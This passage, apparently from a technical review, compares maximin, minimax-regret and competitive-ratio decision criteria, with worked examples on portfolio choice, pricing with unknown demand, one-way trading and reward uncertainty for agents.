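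Liu and Seiler measured both robust designs against the varying benchmark. The one designed for that benchmark did consistently better, especially when Δ was far from zero, but the comparison favours it because it was designed to minimize the score being used. It also exceeded its calculated limit of 3.75 when Δ was near 1. Liu and Seiler had approximated the effect of Δ with a straight line to make the problem solvable, and the error from this approximation appeared near the edge of the range.

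A varying benchmark is harder to compute in both settings, but it is the right one if the decision maker will keep the old policy whenever the new one is rejected. Both policies would then face the same scenario, so the old policy's return in other scenarios is irrelevant. A fixed benchmark is appropriate when the harm depends on the return itself. If a firm goes bankrupt once it loses more than 5, it still goes bankrupt under a new policy that loses 9, even if the old policy would have lost 10.

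## Testing each criterion by the others, 2013 to 2026

Every criterion ranks its own choice first, so a comparison is informative only if it scores each choice by the other criteria. If each choice still scores close to the best, a decision maker need not worry much about which criterion to adopt.

### Absolute and regret-based portfolios

In 2013, Hauser and colleagues compared the absolute and deviation criteria for investors. They started from Harry Markowitz's mean-variance model. One version of it scores a portfolio by its expected return minus a penalty for the variance of that return. Investors have to estimate both quantities, and each set of plausible estimates is a scenario.

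A small example shows how much the criteria can differ. An investor puts a share x of her money in stocks and the rest in cash, which earns nothing. Stocks have an expected return μ of either 2 or 10, and the portfolio's score is μx − 5x². If she knew μ, she would hold 20% in stocks when μ is 2 and 100% when μ is 10, for scores of 0.2 and 5.

| Criterion | Share in stocks | Score if μ = 2 | Score if μ = 10 | Worst shortfall | Worst ratio |
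|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 20% | **0.2** | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.36 |
| Relative | 33% | 0.11 | 2.78 | 2.22 | **0.56** |
| Deviation | 60% | −0.6 | 4.2 | **0.8** | −3 |

The deviation criterion selects a share of 60%, midway between 20% and 100%, because the shortfall here is five times the squared distance from the ideal share. The absolute portfolio's worst shortfall is four times the deviation portfolio's, which is the smallest possible. If μ is 2, the deviation portfolio scores below zero, while holding only cash would score zero.

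Hauser and colleagues studied computation. They did not measure such losses or compare portfolios numerically, so their paper cannot show which criterion serves investors better. The deviation problem is manageable for a list of scenarios, as described earlier, but statistical estimates of expected returns usually come with an ellipsoid of plausible values, which makes the problem intractable in general. The paper replaces it with a solvable problem that yields a permitted portfolio and an upper limit on its regret. The replacement is exact if the portfolio has to satisfy at most one inequality constraint.

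The paper also points out that the scenario optimum can be defined in two ways. Suppose an investor wants the lowest variance with an expected return of at least 5. Her own portfolio must reach 5 in every scenario, since she does not know which is true. The hindsight portfolio may have to reach 5 only in the true scenario, or in all of them. The first definition sets a more demanding benchmark because it leaves more portfolios to choose from.

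*Relative Robust Portfolio Optimisation with Benchmark Regret* (Simões, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) compared a portfolio's volatility with that of chosen benchmark portfolios. It also proposed limiting regret while optimizing another objective. A review, *Robust Portfolio Selection Problems* (2021), says of this work that minimizing regret seemed to protect investors more than the absolute criterion did. But the absolute criterion by definition minimizes the worst volatility over the chosen scenarios, so minimizing regret cannot produce a lower one. Any extra protection must appear under another measure or in market conditions outside those scenarios.

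*Portfolio Selection Under Uncertainty* computes a maximin portfolio and a minimax-regret portfolio from each of several subsamples of the same data, to avoid overfitting to one sample. A rule can also overfit to the criterion used to choose it, and Anunrojwong and colleagues measured the resulting loss in performance.

### A common scale for the losses

Payoffs, shortfalls and ratios are on different scales, so Anunrojwong and colleagues compare a rule's result under each criterion with the best result that any rule could achieve under it. They call this relative performance:

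- on the absolute criterion, the rule's worst payoff divided by the highest attainable worst payoff,
- on the deviation criterion, the lowest attainable worst regret divided by the rule's worst regret,
- on the relative criterion, the rule's worst ratio divided by the highest attainable worst ratio.

The fraction for regret is inverted because lower regret is better. A score of 50% means that the rule's worst regret is twice the smallest possible.

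In the example of P, Q and R, a decision maker who can randomize never needs R, so they only have to choose the probability of picking P rather than Q.

| Mixture chosen for | Weight on P | Absolute score | Deviation score | Relative score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute criterion | 100% | 100% | 10% | 48% | 10% |
| Deviation criterion | 10% | 28% | 100% | 45% | 28% |
| Relative criterion | 53% | 63% | 19% | 100% | 19% |
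| All three together | 25% | 40% | 40% | 64% | **40%** |

The last mixture maximizes the lowest of the three scores. It avoids the very low scores of the other mixtures, but it is not the best under any single criterion.

### Pricing with unknown demand

Anunrojwong and colleagues applied this scale to a seller who has one item and does not know what buyers will pay. Each buyer values the item at between 0 and 1 and accepts any price up to that value. A scenario is a distribution of values, and its optimum is the highest average revenue the seller could get from a single price if they knew the distribution. The seller may draw the price at random.

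The simplest case can be worked out by hand. Suppose the seller knows only that every buyer's value is at least 0.1.

| Rule | How it sets the price | Worst revenue | Worst regret | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Always 0.1 | **0.10** | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Deviation | At random between 0.37 and 1 | 0 | **0.37** | 0 |
| Relative | 0.1 with probability 30%, otherwise at random between 0.1 and 1 | 0.03 | 0.70 | **0.30** |

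If every buyer values the item at 0.1, no higher price produces a sale. The absolute rule therefore always charges 0.1, and loses 0.90 if every buyer would have paid 1. The deviation rule always charges more than 0.1, because losing the sale to buyers with that value adds at most 0.1 in regret. It randomizes the price so that regret is 0.37 whenever all buyers share a value between 0.37 and 1. But it earns nothing if they all value the item at 0.1, so it scores zero on the absolute and relative criteria. The relative rule earns 30% of the buyers' average value, whatever the distribution.

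In the full study, the seller knows the upper limit of 1 and either one further fact, such as the mean, or two, the mean and variance. Each known quantity ranges over a grid from 0.1 to 0.9, and Anunrojwong and colleagues report the lowest score across the grid. Where several rules are optimal under one criterion, they use the one that does best under the criterion being tested, so an unlucky choice among tied rules cannot explain the low scores.

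| What the seller knows | Absolute rule: regret, ratio | Deviation rule: revenue, ratio | Relative rule: revenue, regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58%, 75% | 45%, 44% | 68%, 93% |
| Mean and variance | 51%, 67% | 49%, 58% | 78%, 71% |
| Median | 41%, 34% | 0%, 0% | 41%, 52% |
| Lower bound | 41%, 33% | 0%, 0% | 31%, 53% |

With the mean known, the absolute rule's worst regret can be 72% higher than necessary, since 1 / 0.58 is about 1.72. The relative rule almost matches the deviation rule on regret, at 93%, but can guarantee about a third less revenue than the absolute rule. The deviation rule loses more than half on both the absolute and relative measures.

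The lower-bound example accounts for the last row. The absolute rule's regret score there is 0.37 / 0.90, or 41%, and its ratio score is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The relative rule's revenue score is 30% instead of 31% because the study allows only 101 possible values, whereas the example allows any value in the range.

The deviation rule does badly in all four settings because it often puts no probability on low prices, and some distributions then produce few sales or none. But these figures are the lowest over many cases. When the median is high, or the mean is high and the variance is held fixed, the deviation rule gives a better guarantee across all three criteria than either of the other rules.

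### One rule for all three criteria

Anunrojwong and colleagues then looked for the pricing rule with the highest guaranteed score across all three criteria. Their search has three steps:

1. Find the best attainable worst revenue, worst regret and worst ratio separately.
2. Pick a target c, such as 80%, and check whether any rule achieves at least 80% of the best worst revenue and worst ratio while keeping its worst regret to at most the minimum divided by 0.8.
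3. Raise c if such a rule exists, lower it if not, and repeat until the highest possible c is known.

The check covers infinitely many distributions, each with its own optimum. A regret of at most δ means that no single price would have earned over δ more than the rule, so the optimum can be replaced with one condition for each possible price. For a given price, the worst distribution solves a linear program, because revenue, means, variances around a known mean and medians are all linear in the probabilities of the values. Duality, a standard result, turns these worst-case conditions into ordinary linear constraints. With 101 values, the whole check is one linear program with tens of thousands of constraints.

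The table compares this combined rule with the best of the three single-criterion rules. Each figure is a rule's lowest score across all criteria and cases.

| What the seller knows | Best single-criterion rule | Its lowest score | Combined rule's lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Relative | 68% | **92%** |
| Mean and variance | Relative | 71% | **86%** |
| Median | Relative | 41% | **61%** |
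| Lower bound | Absolute | 33% | **58%** |

When the seller knows that values are at least 0.1, the combined rule charges 0.1 with probability 58%. It never charges between 0.1 and 0.33, spreads 15% of the probability over prices from 0.33 to 0.77, and puts the remaining 27% on higher prices. Its worst revenue, 0.058, and its worst ratio, 0.18, are each 58% of the highest guarantee any rule can achieve. Its worst regret is 0.63, and the lowest worst-case regret any rule can achieve is 58% of that.

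The guarantee varies widely from case to case. If the median is 0.6, the combined rule achieves 98% on every criterion, while each single-criterion rule falls below 85% on at least one. A seller who knows the mean therefore has little reason to worry about which of the three criteria to use. The criteria still conflict for a seller who knows only a lower bound, because even the best compromise may give up 42% of the attainable worst-case revenue.

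Surprisingly, the guarantee is lower when the seller knows the variance as well as the mean. Extra information has two opposing effects, and either can be larger. It rules out some distributions, which helps the combined rule, but it also improves the best attainable result under each criterion, which raises the standard the rule is compared with.

The same thing can happen with P and Q. Suppose there is a third possible scenario, Slump, in which every option pays 1. Every mixture then has a worst payoff of 1 and scores 100% on the absolute criterion. Only the other two criteria have to be balanced, and putting 18% of the weight on P guarantees about 56% on all three. If the decision maker learns that Slump is impossible, P guarantees 10 again, so the absolute criterion has to be balanced too, and the best guarantee falls to 40%. The percentage falls because its denominator has risen, not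 because knowing more has left the decision maker worse off.

### From prices to reward functions

The search would work for an agent with a short list of reward hypotheses. A policy's return is linear in its expected visits to states and actions, so all three conditions are linear constraints once the optimal return in each scenario is known. However, the meaning of the resulting percentage depends on features of pricing that reward functions may lack.

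Revenue is measured in money under every distribution of buyers, but there may be no common unit for comparing rewards under different hypotheses. In the token example, a blue token is worth 10, and the best combined mixture puts 25% on P, with a guarantee of 40%. If the designers count a blue token as 1 instead, all three criteria select the same mixture, with 53% on P, and the guarantee rises to 100%, even though each policy collects the same tokens as before. A high guarantee under reward uncertainty may therefore reflect the choice of units rather than a good compromise.

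The scores also depend on revenue never being negative, which keeps them between 0 and 1. In the portfolio example, the deviation portfolio's worst score is −0.6 and the best attainable is 0.2, so its relative performance on the absolute criterion would be −300%. If an agent has the option of doing nothing and cannot rule out either a reward function or its negation, the highest attainable worst-case return is zero, and the score is undefined. Adding the margin over a demonstrator as a fourth criterion would create the same problem, since the best guaranteed margin is often zero.

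Experiments on uncertain rewards show that the benchmark changes behaviour. For example, BROIL's two versions took different routes through the same grid. The different routes do not by themselves show how much a policy loses when measured against the other benchmark.

### Adjustable regret

Instead of combining three fixed criteria, a decision maker can move gradually from one to another. Lan, in *Fine Control of Conservatism for Robust Optimization by Adjustable Regret*, does this with the benchmark β z*(s), a multiple of the scenario optimum. The criterion is to

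choose x to minimize the maximum over s of β z*(s) − f(x, s).

Raising β from 0 to 1 moves the rule from the absolute criterion through the relative one to the deviation criterion. When β exceeds 1, no option can reach the benchmark in any scenario with a positive optimum, and the gap is largest where the optimum is high. The rule therefore gives the most weight to the most promising scenarios. As β grows without limit, the rule approaches the maximax criterion, which selects the option with the best possible payoff.

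Let D(β) be the minimum in the formula. In any scenario with optimum z, the chosen option earns at least βz − D(β). Lan uses this guarantee to set β. Experts estimate the most likely value of the optimum, and the decision maker picks the β that gives the highest guarantee at that value.

Lan's main application is one-way trading. A trader has one unit of a good, such as gasoline, to sell over T days at prices between m and M. Each day the trader sees the price and decides how much to sell, and must sell whatever is left on the last day. The scenario optimum is the highest price over the whole period. Lan solves the problem exactly. With n days left after today and a highest price so far of h, the trader should keep no more than

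βn × (1 − ((h − m) / (M − m))^(1/n)),

and sell the rest today. A larger β means keeping more for later. The minimum adjusted regret, for β of at least 1/T, is

D(β) = β(M − m)(1 − 1/(βT))^T − (1 − β)m.

Setting this to zero gives the competitive ratio, which earlier researchers had derived by a much longer argument.

Lan ran 10,000 simulations of five days of trading, with prices between 1 and 3. The table shows the average revenues from these simulations and the worst cases calculated from the formulas.

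| Rule | β | Share sold on day 1 at a price of 2 | Worst regret | Worst ratio | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0 | 100% | 2.00 | 0.33 | 2.40 |
| Relative | 0.72 | 54% | 0.84 | **0.72** | 2.52 |
| Deviation | 1 | 36% | **0.66** | 0.61 | 2.56 |
| Expert estimate | 2.57 | 0% | 1.33 | 0.43 | **2.64** |

The relative and deviation rules are fairly close here. The relative rule scores 78% on regret, and the deviation rule scores 85% on the ratio. Neither loses anything on the absolute criterion, because the price may stay at 1 throughout, and then every rule earns 1. The absolute rule sells at once only because the trader reapplies the worst case after seeing each price. It scores 33% on regret and 46% on the ratio, so it is the only rule that does badly on the others' criteria.

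As in the portfolio example, the absolute criterion is the most cautious and the deviation criterion the least. Lan cites several numerical studies that found this order in problems that maximize a reward.

The expert-based rule earned about 10% more on average than the absolute rule and 3% more than the deviation rule. But Lan chose a price distribution to highlight the method's advantage, with high prices more common than low ones, and assumed the experts' estimate was accurate. A policy designed to maximize average revenue for that distribution earned 2.73.

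Raising β does not always raise average earnings. A trader with an extremely large β would sell almost everything on the last day and earn the average price of 2.4, the same as a trader who follows the absolute rule and sells on the first day. A trader with β = 2.57 earns more on average but is less protected against a fall in price. This trader would sell nothing on day 1 at any price up to 2.33. If the price started at 2.33, then fell to 1 and stayed there, the trader would earn 1 and miss out on 1.33, twice the worst regret under the deviation rule.
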